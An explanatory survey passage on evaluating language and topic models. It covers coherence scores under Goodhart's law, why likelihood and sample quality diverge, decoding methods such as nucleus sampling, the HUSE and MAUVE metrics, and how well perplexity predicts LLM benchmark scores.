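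Top2Vec did best in the mixing task, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed mixtures and false alarms) of 0.80. CFMF-emb scored 0.75, and the other four were close together. These results partly agree with topic diversity, an automatic measure of the proportion of top words that are different. LDA with ten topics had a diversity of 0.80, meaning its 100 top words included 80 different ones, while Top2Vec's diversity was between 0.98 and 1. But CFMF-emb did better than CFMF there despite its lower diversity.

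The mixing results are less reliable than the intrusion results because the students often disagreed about mixing. Fleiss' kappa was 0.27 for mixing and 0.69 for word intrusion, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The mixing task also depends partly on coherence, since a muddled topic can look like two topics. Even so, Top2Vec came last in one human task and first in the other, so no single automatic score could have agreed with both.

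### When a validated score becomes a target

Researchers had checked coherence scores mainly on topics from LDA and similar models. These checks could become outdated even if nobody tried to raise the scores, as C_v's poor results on new LDA topics show. Using a score to design and select models creates a further problem. Hoyle and colleagues asked whether topic models were subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

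Suppose a coherence score is the sum of a topic's quality and some other feature, such as the rarity of its words, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. If both have the same standard deviation among older models, the score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and on average half of any increase in the score is an increase in quality. If the other feature's standard deviation doubles among new models while that of quality stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the average share falls to a fifth. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest score would then be selecting mostly for rare words.

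This matches several findings from Hoyle and colleagues. D-VAE had the highest NPMI and the least familiar words, and its lead largely disappeared when people judged the topics. Another neural model, from 2020, had much higher NPMI values than the topics on which Lau and colleagues had tested the score, so nobody knew whether values that high still meant better topics. However, Hoyle and colleagues did not compare models selected by NPMI with models selected another way. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of making NPMI a target from the effect of changing the type of model.

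In 2011, Mimno and colleagues had tested the effect of optimizing for coherence. They built a variant of LDA in which assigning a word to a topic also raises the topic's probability for other words that often occur in the same documents as that word. This raised the average coherence score. The variant's held-out likelihood was higher than LDA's early in training but lower by the end, so likelihood and coherence again favoured different models.

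Optimizing the score might have broken its link with human judgement, so they asked the experts to judge 200 topics from the two models without telling them which model each came from. The score still identified bad topics well, for both the variant and LDA. The experts called 13.5% of the variant's topics bad, compared with 16.5% of LDA's, but this difference was not statistically significant. The score therefore remained useful after it was optimized, but its increase was not evidence of an equally clear benefit to readers. *Improving Topic Coherence with Regularized Topic Models* (Newman et al., 2011) reported a more favourable result from using outside text to guide training, with better coherence and interpretability across thirteen data sets.

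Lim and Lauw tried to make validation less dependent on particular models by sampling word lists without a topic model. On three large collections, the coherence scores they selected did not contradict one another. Most of these scores rely on similar co-occurrence counts, so their consistency does not by itself show that they agree with readers.

Coherence scores need checking against human judgements more than perplexity does, because they have no theoretical justification comparable to that of held-out likelihood. The main reason to trust them is that they have agreed with people in the past, and researchers need to test that agreement again when the models, the texts or the intended readers change substantially. Hoyle and colleagues' surveys for three models on two collections cost $2,084.91 in total, including a pilot.

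## Why good likelihood and good samples can come apart, 2015 to 2021

Intrusion tasks and coherence scores measure the quality of the topics inside a model. As neural networks improved, people could also judge a generative model by its samples, the images or texts it produces. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that a model's likelihood and the quality of its samples can be almost independent. Its argument uses contrived models, but studies of real language models over the next six years found milder forms of the same problem.

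### A model that produces noise 99% of the time

Suppose a model p predicts images very well, and a model q produces only white noise, like an untuned television. A third model combines them, drawing from q 99% of the time and from p the other 1%. Nearly all of its samples are worthless, but the probability it gives to a test image x is

0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x) ≥ 0.01 · p(x)

The noisy model's log likelihood is therefore lower than that of p alone by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This limit is the same for images of any size, while the log likelihood grows with the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the log likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands of nats. The noisy model could easily have a higher log likelihood than another model whose samples all look better.

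The argument, which Theis and colleagues took from van den Oord and Dambre, also works for text. Suppose a good model has a perplexity of 20 on 200-word texts, and the noise model picks every word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The 4.61 nats come to 0.023 nats per word over 200 words, so the combined model's perplexity is at most 2.3% higher, or about 20.5.

Almost all of this loss in log-likelihood comes from the first word. Before it, the odds are 99 to 1 that the text is noise. A real word has a probability of about 1/20 under the good model and 1/50,000 under the noise model. After one real word, the odds are therefore 25 to 1 in favour of the good model, and after two they are about 63,000 to 1. From then on, the combined model predicts as well as the good one. When the combined model generates its own text, it has no real words to correct the odds, so 99% of its texts are noise.

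Theis and colleagues used the same reasoning to defend likelihood. If the task is to label a photograph or fill in its missing pixels, the photograph shows that it isn't noise, so the combined model does about as well as p. Bad samples are therefore weak evidence that a model will do badly at such tasks. They concluded that researchers should evaluate a model on its intended application, much as Chang and colleagues had advised for topic models.

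### One random word in a hundred

A small amount of noise at each word is more realistic than whole texts of noise. Suppose a language model replaces 1% of each next-word distribution with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

new probability = 0.99 · old probability + 0.01 · (1/50,000)

No word loses more than 1% of its probability, so perplexity rises by a factor of at most 1/0.99, from 20 to 20.2. But about 87% of 200-word texts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) contain at least one noise draw. Few of the 50,000 words fit at any given point, so a careful reader would find something wrong with most of these texts.

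With 0.1% noise, perplexity would be at most 20.02 and about 18% of texts would contain a noise draw. A researcher could easily dismiss the difference in perplexity between the two noisy models, which is less than 1%, but the noisier one spoils almost five times as many texts.

Noise in a model's predictions can even improve perplexity, because a single test word with zero probability makes perplexity infinite. For this reason, people who build n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, smooth the probabilities. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) proposed that a neural language model also behaves like a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. They call this an idealized assumption, and a real model's errors are surely less random.

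They also showed how one bad word can lead to others. Text from an unsmoothed 5-gram model was locally coherent, but with uniform smoothing it turned into gibberish soon after a noise word appeared. The resulting context had never occurred in the training data, so the model could draw the next word only from the smoothing distribution. The 87% figure counts texts with at least one noise draw and doesn't measure how much of the later text is also damaged.

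### Memorized samples

A model can also produce excellent samples but have a very poor likelihood. The simplest example is a lookup table that stores the training images and displays one at random. Its samples are all real photographs, but it assigns zero probability to any photograph outside the training set. Adding imperceptible noise to the stored images makes that probability nonzero, but the likelihood remains very poor.

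Researchers often tried to rule out memorization by printing each sample beside the most similar training image. Theis and colleagues found that this check is easy to defeat. They used the usual pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity, and shifting an image by only two pixels could change which training image was closest. A model that stored slightly shifted copies of training images would therefore pass. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) also warned that the visual quality of samples can mislead.

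Reporting both likelihood and sample quality doesn't solve the problem. Consider a mixture that outputs a memorized image 99% of the time and samples from a good model the rest of the time. Its samples are nearly perfect, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats below the good model's. It does well on both measures, but its convincing samples come mostly from the memorized images and its good likelihood comes from the good model.

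These constructions show what is possible, which may be far from typical. In 2013, Gerhard and colleagues found that people were more likely to mistake an image model's samples for real images when the model had a higher likelihood. Theis and colleagues replied that the images were small patches and that all the models had been trained to maximize likelihood, so the correlation might disappear with other models. That is a good reason not to generalize the finding, but likelihood may still be a useful guide when comparing similar models.

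### Missing a real possibility or allowing a bad one

The two kinds of failure correspond to the two directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of human text, P, and the model's distribution, Q. Maximum likelihood training minimizes KL(P‖Q), which is an average over human text. The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), is an average over text the model generates.

Suppose a question has two sensible answers, and people give each of them half the time. Model A almost always gives the first answer and gives the second with probability 0.0001. Model B gives each answer a quarter of the time and produces nonsense the other half of the time.

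| Model | KL(P‖Q), in nats | KL(Q‖P), in nats | Sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.91 | 0.69 | 100% |
| B | 0.69 | infinite | 50% |

Model B has a far better likelihood because putting a share w of a model's probability on nonsense adds only −log(1 − w) to its loss, which is 0.01 nats when w is 1% and 0.69 nats when it is half. The loss on a real answer with probability q is −log q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. If training does not determine exactly which continuations are impossible, it is safest to leave some probability on all of them.

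Theis and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data from several clusters. Minimizing KL(P‖Q) gave a wide distribution that covered all the clusters but put much of its probability on the empty space between them. Minimizing either of two other measures gave a narrow distribution that fitted only one cluster. The choice of measure matters because real models are imperfect; all three would give the same answer with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match all the clusters.

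A person who rates one sample at a time would prefer Model A, since every answer is sensible and the rater can't see that the second is missing. A chatbot that always replies "I don't know" could pass such a test for the same reason. Showing people several samples at once helps only partly. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers gave varied sets of responses low diversity ratings when the quality was poor, and struggled to judge sets of more than ten.

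### The most probable text is often bad

The quality of a model's text also depends on the decoding method, the rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. Common methods include:

- Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word.
- Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones.
- Pure sampling, which draws each word from the model's full distribution.
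- Temperature sampling, which raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales. A temperature t below 1 favours probable words.
- Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable words.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It draws from the smallest set of words whose total probability reaches p. Suppose the four most probable words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.05, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.03. With p = 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps the first four, which total 0.97, and divides their probabilities by 0.97 so that they sum to 1. The number of words it keeps changes with the context, whereas top-k always keeps the same number.

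They used GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to continue 5,000 passages from the web. For each method, they measured how often the text ended in a loop and what perplexity GPT-2 Large gave to its own output:

| Source of text | Perplexity | Texts ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 beams) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
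| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The model's perplexity on greedy text was about one-eighth of its perplexity on human text, although most of the greedy text was repetitive. In one example, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs, which makes repetition likely to continue and gives repetitive text a low generative perplexity. Pure sampling instead drew too many improbable words, and its text often became incoherent.

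*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured how quality changes between these extremes. Crowdworkers rated 100 continuations of 30 tokens each, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Average quality rose with log probability up to about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this the "likelihood trap". Fewer than 0.5% of randomly drawn continuations were more probable than the turning point, so higher likelihood went with better ratings over nearly the whole range of text the model normally produces. The trap mainly affects methods that search for the most probable text.

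Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so a text in which every word is predictable will seem unnatural. But even a perfect model's most probable output can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would doubt the 70% figure. A typical sequence has about 700 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences, even though each is less probable than all heads.

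In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea on stories and summaries. They proposed that human-like text should have a negative log probability close to the model's entropy, which is the average value for text sampled from the model. Five people rated each text for quality. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than those outside that range, and the worst texts tended to be much too probable.

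However, text can have the right probability and still be bad. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) generated the first 15% of each text at random, then chose words that brought its perplexity close to that of human text. The perplexities matched almost exactly (12.55 against 12.60), but the text was unintelligible. Zhang and colleagues also found that raters preferred continuations from temperature sampling at t = 0.7 to equally probable ones from pure sampling.

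Later work has mostly kept the observation that high-probability text can be bad, but has changed the explanation. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that a few bad training examples can cause the problem even when the model has no errors. Suppose one in 1,000 translations in the training data is blank by mistake, and a long sentence has 100,000 equally good translations. A perfect model of that data gives the blank a probability of 0.001 and each good translation only about 0.00001. The blank is the most probable output, although the model produces it only once in 1,000 times when sampled.

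Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable text was more fluent and relevant when they searched only among texts of a given length, which rules out blanks and other very short outputs. Some kinds of bad text remained even in LLaMA-7B, a newer and larger model than GPT-2. Images show a similar effect. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found that images with unusually high likelihood under diffusion models often look cartoonish or blurry, even when the training data contain no such images.

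Theis returned to the problem in *What makes an image realistic?* (2024), arguing that neither high probability nor typical probability is enough for realism. The question is whether an observation could plausibly be a random draw from the distribution, and an ideal "universal critic" would detect any regularity that such a draw should not have. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), which applies the idea to compression, gives an approximate version:

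log(1/P(x)) − K(x)

K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. For 1,000 heads from the biased coin, the first term is about 515 bits, but a much shorter program can print the sequence, so the score is high and the sequence is suspicious. For a typical sequence, both terms are about 881 bits, so the score is close to zero. No program can calculate K(x) in general, so any practical critic has to approximate it.

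### How strongly people preferred truncated sampling

Top-k and nucleus sampling both truncate the distribution, setting the probability of unlikely words to zero. Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 ratings for each of 200 texts per decoding method, but reported them only as part of a combined score, HUSE. Pillutla and colleagues published more direct evidence. They showed people two continuations of the same web text and asked which was more likely to be by a human, collecting 90 answers for each pair of sources. From these answers they calculated Bradley-Terry scores, which predict the outcome of a comparison:

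chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of i − score of j)/100))

| GPT-2 size | Pure sampling | Nucleus sampling | Predicted share choosing nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −27.5 | −15.8 | 53% |
| Medium | −30.8 | −3.4 | 57% |
| Large | −6.9 | 12.6 | 55% |
| XL | 9.0 | 15.7 | 52% |

Human text scored 47.3, meaning people would choose it over the best GPT-2 text only 58% of the time, so the preference for nucleus sampling was consistent but small. It also appeared at all four sizes when people judged which text was more interesting and which made more sense. Pillutla and colleagues assigned ties at random, which moves the percentages towards 50%. A share based on only 90 answers also has a standard error of about five points, so the agreement across sizes is better evidence than any single row.

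In these results, perplexity mostly agreed with human judgements when comparing GPT-2 models of different sizes, but not when comparing decoding methods. With nucleus sampling, larger models always had lower perplexity, and people always found their text more human-like. (The perplexities were smoothed, since truncation would otherwise make them infinite.) With pure sampling, the only disagreement was that people slightly preferred the small model to the medium one. When the model stayed the same and only the decoding method changed, perplexity was lower for pure sampling at every size, but people preferred nucleus sampling. For GPT-2 XL, the smoothed perplexity was 11.4 with pure sampling and 13.7 with nucleus sampling.

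People who rate single texts do not see what truncation removes. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decoding methods at equal levels of diversity, which they measured by the entropy of the output. They described the aim of generation as maximizing

G = Q + λ · H

where Q is the average human rating, H is the entropy and λ is the importance of diversity for the task. A translator might set λ near zero, while a storyteller would want it higher.

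Zhang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of methods and settings and obtained more than 38,000 paired ratings. Pure sampling had the highest diversity and the lowest quality. At high diversity, top-k, nucleus and temperature sampling did about equally well, but at low diversity nucleus sampling was best, followed by top-k. Much of the improvement over pure sampling therefore came from giving up diversity for quality, which any of these methods could do. Agreement between raters was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.196), but the main preferences were the same when Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the study with a second group of workers.

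Later researchers kept truncation but improved on the nucleus rule. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 allows no other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues proposed removing a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and one that depends on the entropy of the distribution. In about 300 comparisons of the endings of long documents, people preferred this method 53% of the time and nucleus sampling 40%. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every word drawn has some chance of occurring in real text. This supports truncation as a way of removing noise, though a threshold high enough to give the guarantee may also remove good words.

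### HUSE

In 2019 researchers often reported a model's perplexity together with human ratings of its beam search output. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, pointed out that this can make a model seem both diverse and good when it is only one or the other, depending on the decoding method. Their score, HUSE, evaluates a single way of generating text:

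1. Collect 100 sentences by people and 100 by the model.
2. Ask 20 people to rate how typical each sentence is, and average their ratings.
3. Calculate the log probability the model gives to each sentence, divided by its length.
4. Treat these two numbers as coordinates, and guess whether each sentence is human or machine-written from its 16 nearest neighbours.
5. Double the error rate of the guesses.

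A score of 1 means that guesses are no better than chance, and 0 means that they are always right. Two numbers are enough in theory, because the best possible guess is "human" whenever a sentence is more probable in human text than under the model. The model gives its own probability for the sentence, and the typicality rating is a proxy for the probability in human text. For short sentences from Reddit, the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's frequency.

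With perfect information, the score would equal the overlap between the two distributions, and it would be low for each of the artificial models. If an otherwise perfect model produced noise 99% of the time, the overlap would be about 0.01. With 1% noise at each word, it would be about 0.13 for 200-word texts, assuming that noise words never fit. A lookup table would score close to zero because it gives no probability to new human sentences.

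Hashimoto and colleagues also calculated the score from the human ratings alone, as a measure of quality. The additional information that the model's probabilities provide then gives a measure of diversity:

diversity = 1 + HUSE − quality

| Task and temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, t = 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, t = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
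| Chat replies, t = 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, t = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The lower temperature greatly improved human ratings of both systems but reduced their HUSE scores. In one example, people gave the same rating to a human headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and to the model's duller version. The model assigned the human headline an extremely low probability, which the raters could not have known.

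HUSE needs about 4,000 ratings for each system and access to the model's probabilities. A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one, because imperfect ratings can only hide differences between human and machine text.

Truncation causes a more serious problem. A long enough human text will probably contain a word that nucleus sampling would have excluded, so the method gives the text zero probability, which makes it easy to identify as human. When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE, nucleus and top-k sampling scored nearly zero even though people favoured them. They then mixed 10% of the original distribution back in, and nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94 and pure sampling scored 0.67. The nucleus and top-k scores therefore describe smoothed versions of the methods, not the ones people use. Whether the near-zero scores were unfair depends on how much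 it matters that a system can never write certain sentences.

### MAUVE

Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to work from samples alone, without human ratings or the model's probabilities. It treats bad text as a large KL(Q‖P) and missing text as a large KL(P‖Q). Nobody can calculate these for whole texts, so MAUVE simplifies the texts first:

1. Collect about 5,000 human texts and 5,000 from the model.
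2. Use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, and group the embeddings into 500 clusters.
3. Count the share of human texts (P) and of model texts (Q) in each cluster.
4. Mix the two sets of shares in many different proportions. For each mixture R, calculate KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R).
5. Convert each divergence to exp(−5 · KL), plot the pairs as a curve and take the area under it. A score of 1 means that the two sets of shares are identical.

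Comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two keeps the divergences finite. If human texts (P) fall equally into two clusters and the model's texts (Q) all fall into the first, KL(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives the second cluster no probability. An equal mixture (R) gives the clusters probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so KL(Q‖R) is 0.29 and KL(P‖R) is 0.14. These divergences give the point (0.24, 0.49) on the curve.

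GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score was 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with pure sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Across the eight combinations of model size and sampling method in the human study, MAUVE's rank correlation with people's judgements was 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.81 for how interesting it was and 0.86 for how sensible it was. The correlations for generative perplexity were 0.81, 0.64 and 0.74 respectively.

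MAUVE's ranking of the eight systems had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking, and differed only in the order of two neighbouring pairs. In both pairs, MAUVE ranked a smaller model with nucleus sampling above a larger one with pure sampling, and people reversed the order. The agreement is impressive, but all eight systems were versions of GPT-2, and coherence scores had also agreed closely with people on the few topic models used to test them.

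MAUVE scores depend on how they are calculated. Smaller samples and fewer clusters both raise the score, so scores from studies with different settings are not comparable. Replacing the GPT-2 embeddings with embeddings from another model, RoBERTa, lowered the score of GPT-2 Small with pure sampling from 0.59 to 0.17 but barely changed the ranking of the systems.

Researchers have continued to use MAUVE but have revised their explanation of why it works. *RankGen* (2022) used it to show that choosing among a model's outputs by perplexity makes the text worse, mainly by adding repetition. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) attributes most of the score's success to comparing clusters of embeddings instead of individual texts. The clusters reflect syntax and coherence but not several kinds of surface change. *MAUVE Scores for Generative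 Models* (2022), a follow-up to the original paper, confirmed that the score does poorly without informative embeddings.

The same insensitivity can hide errors. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) added errors to texts and found that MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings could miss them in some parts of a text. With either GPT-2 or RoBERTa embeddings, MAUVE could also miss swapped sentences. MAUVE can therefore rank whole systems almost identically with two different sets of embeddings, yet detect different errors with each.

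MAUVE also cannot detect memorization. A lookup table that reproduced random training texts would fill the clusters in nearly the same proportions as new human texts, so it would score close to 1. Its high perplexity on held-out text would reveal the memorization.

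## Where perplexity predicts what a large language model can do, and where it fails, 2020 to 2026

In the MAUVE study, larger GPT-2 models usually had lower perplexity and wrote text that people found more human-like. Google's Meena chatbot provided much stronger evidence of this link in 2020. Later researchers have mostly compared perplexity with benchmark scores, which measure the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Perplexity predicts these scores well in some comparisons and hardly at all in others.

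### Meena

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Its only training goal was to predict the next token well. The researchers asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

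The second question matters because a dull chatbot can do well on the first. Adiwardana and colleagues built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But none of its replies were specific, so its SSA was only 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

Researchers tested Meena in two ways. In the static test, each model replied to the same 1,477 short conversations, and five workers labelled each reply. In the interactive test, workers had 100 conversations with each model about anything they liked.

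The versions of Meena differed in architecture, number of layers and amount of training. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) in the interactive test and 94% in the static test (correlations of about −0.96 and −0.97). The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72% on SSA, compared with 86% for people talking to each other. Individual labels were fairly noisy, since workers agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time and on specificity 66% of the time. The averages were much steadier, and when Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated the best version seven times, its interactive SSA had a standard deviation of only one percentage point.

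This is good evidence that perplexity can track human judgement, because people rated real conversations and chose the topics themselves. But every version of Meena was trained on the same data, used the same vocabulary and generated its replies in the same way, by sampling 20 candidates and keeping the most probable. With beam search, the replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" were mostly variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it." A version of Meena reached an SSA of 79% with tuned decoding and a filter, neither of which perplexity measures.

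Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that better perplexity alone might bring a chatbot to the human level of 86%, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

### Perplexity with different tokenizers

Meena's perplexity of 10.2 cannot be compared with the GPT-2 figures in the previous section, because perplexity is an average per token and models divide text into tokens differently. Meena had a vocabulary of about 8,000 word pieces. A model with a larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, so each token contains more information and is harder to predict.

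Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same probability, 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. A file compressor using either model would need 800 bits to store the passage.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Bits per token | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Perplexity | 9.2 | 16 |
| Bits per character | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Model A seems much better by perplexity, although the two predict the passage equally well. The solution is to divide by a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer:

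bits per character = −log₂ q(text) / (number of characters)

Brown and colleagues reported their 1992 result per character for a similar reason. Bits per byte is the same calculation, but it divides by the number of bytes in the text. The two measures are almost identical for plain English, because each letter takes one byte, but they differ for Chinese, where a character usually takes three.

### Compression and benchmark scores

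In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used bits per character to compare 31 models from different organisations. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in three areas and measured how well each model predicted text from the same area, using web pages for general knowledge, Python code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a model that sees more of a document can predict the rest more easily.

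Across the general-purpose models, average bits per character had a correlation of −0.93 with average benchmark scores. Within the three areas, the correlations ranged from −0.94 to −0.95. A model's average score typically fell about 3 percentage points from the fitted line, so the line could separate strong models from weak ones but not models with close scores.

The correlation weakened when the text did not match the task. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.62 when they compared mathematics scores with predictions of ordinary web pages, and −0.83 when they compared knowledge scores with predictions of Python code.

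In one case, compression may have been a better guide to ability than the benchmark. Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had seen some of the benchmark questions during training, and excluded the models from the mathematics correlation. Test text is easier to replace with fresh material than a benchmark is, so perplexity has an advantage when developers may have trained on the test questions.

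This study is an important exception to the pattern that perplexity works best within one family of models. However, it compared only base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further to act as assistants. Its benchmarks also have fixed answers, so it measured what models can do rather than whether people like their writing.

### Predicting the scores of larger models

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to predict its abilities from smaller models. They often first predict the large model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from the amount of computation used in training, and then predict its benchmark accuracy from that loss.

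Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this method at Apple on models with up to 17 billion parameters. When they fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on each of 12 benchmarks, loss and similar measures usually explained more than 95% of the variance. But predicting larger models' accuracy in two stages gave an average relative error of 6.4% to 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for predicting it directly from computation. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss that carry over into the predicted accuracy.

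All the models followed one training recipe, so more computation improved both their loss and their accuracy. The high correlation between the two therefore does not show that lowering loss without extra computation would raise accuracy by the same amount. The number of topics similarly affected both scores in the 2009 study, although it moved them in opposite directions.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence on that question by comparing several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text, with models of different sizes. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against validation bits per byte, regardless of method or model size. Results on a second, harder set of benchmarks also followed a single curve, but this is less surprising because one loss was being used to predict another. Smaller models answer those questions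 almost at random, so the comparison used the bits per byte that models assigned to the correct answers instead of accuracy.

Smaller differences in loss are less informative. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all the models trained on altered copies of their text had higher average accuracy than the baseline's 41.0%, but the models' ranking by loss did not fully match their ranking by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss, or about 5% in perplexity, corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy. These models had just 150 million parameters, and their scores on single benchmarks were noisy.

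Results also vary from one benchmark to another. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, as loss improved, accuracy showed no trend, varied too much to predict, jumped suddenly, fell, or rose and then fell.

These findings are compatible with those of Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, who used 12 popular benchmarks. When predicting accuracy from computation, they fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance. They warn that predictions can fail below a certain amount of computation, which differs between tasks. Lourie and colleagues also found that the range of models affects the result. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy showed no trend among models with similar losses,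 but a trend was clearer across a wider range. Perplexity had the same limitation in speech recognition in the 1990s.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, instead of its average loss. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on loss. Some of this gain may come from using past accuracy, so it does not show how much information is removed by averaging the losses.

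### The choice of text

The text used to measure perplexity can change which model looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes computer code. When they plotted accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against perplexity on C4, both groups followed the same curve. When they measured perplexity on code instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same perplexity. This is probably because the RedPajama models had learned to predict code, which lowered their perplexity without improving their HellaSwag accuracy.

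On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the text used to measure perplexity changed which training collection seemed better. RedPajama seemed better when perplexity was measured on C4, but C4 seemed better when it was measured on code.

Held-out training text can also mislead a developer working on a single model. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the developers used such text to predict the best batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. To check the prediction, they trained two versions on 2 trillion tokens each, one with the predicted batch size and one with half of it, adjusting the learning rate to match. The smaller batch did significantly better on 10 of 59 benchmarks and significantly worse on one. With that many tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant differences on average, so the smaller batch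 was probably better than the predicted one.

The developers then checked how often ranking models by loss agreed with ranking them by average benchmark score. Agreement was 42% for held-out training documents, 87% for selected web pages, 93% for benchmark text and 94% for selected code. But they had chosen the code partly because it agreed with programming benchmarks, so its agreement may be lower for new models or tasks.

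The relationship between loss and accuracy can also change during training. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage in which loss fell as benchmark scores rose. In the second stage, which used a different mixture of text, models that ended with lower training loss had worse scores. The report suggests that the new mixture did not match the benchmarks. For example, about 10% of the mixture was code, so a model could improve its average loss while getting worse at programming.

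### Tuning on examples and preferences

After learning to predict text, most assistants go through further training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to give answers that this second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. (People's preferences have biases of their own, which a later section discusses.)

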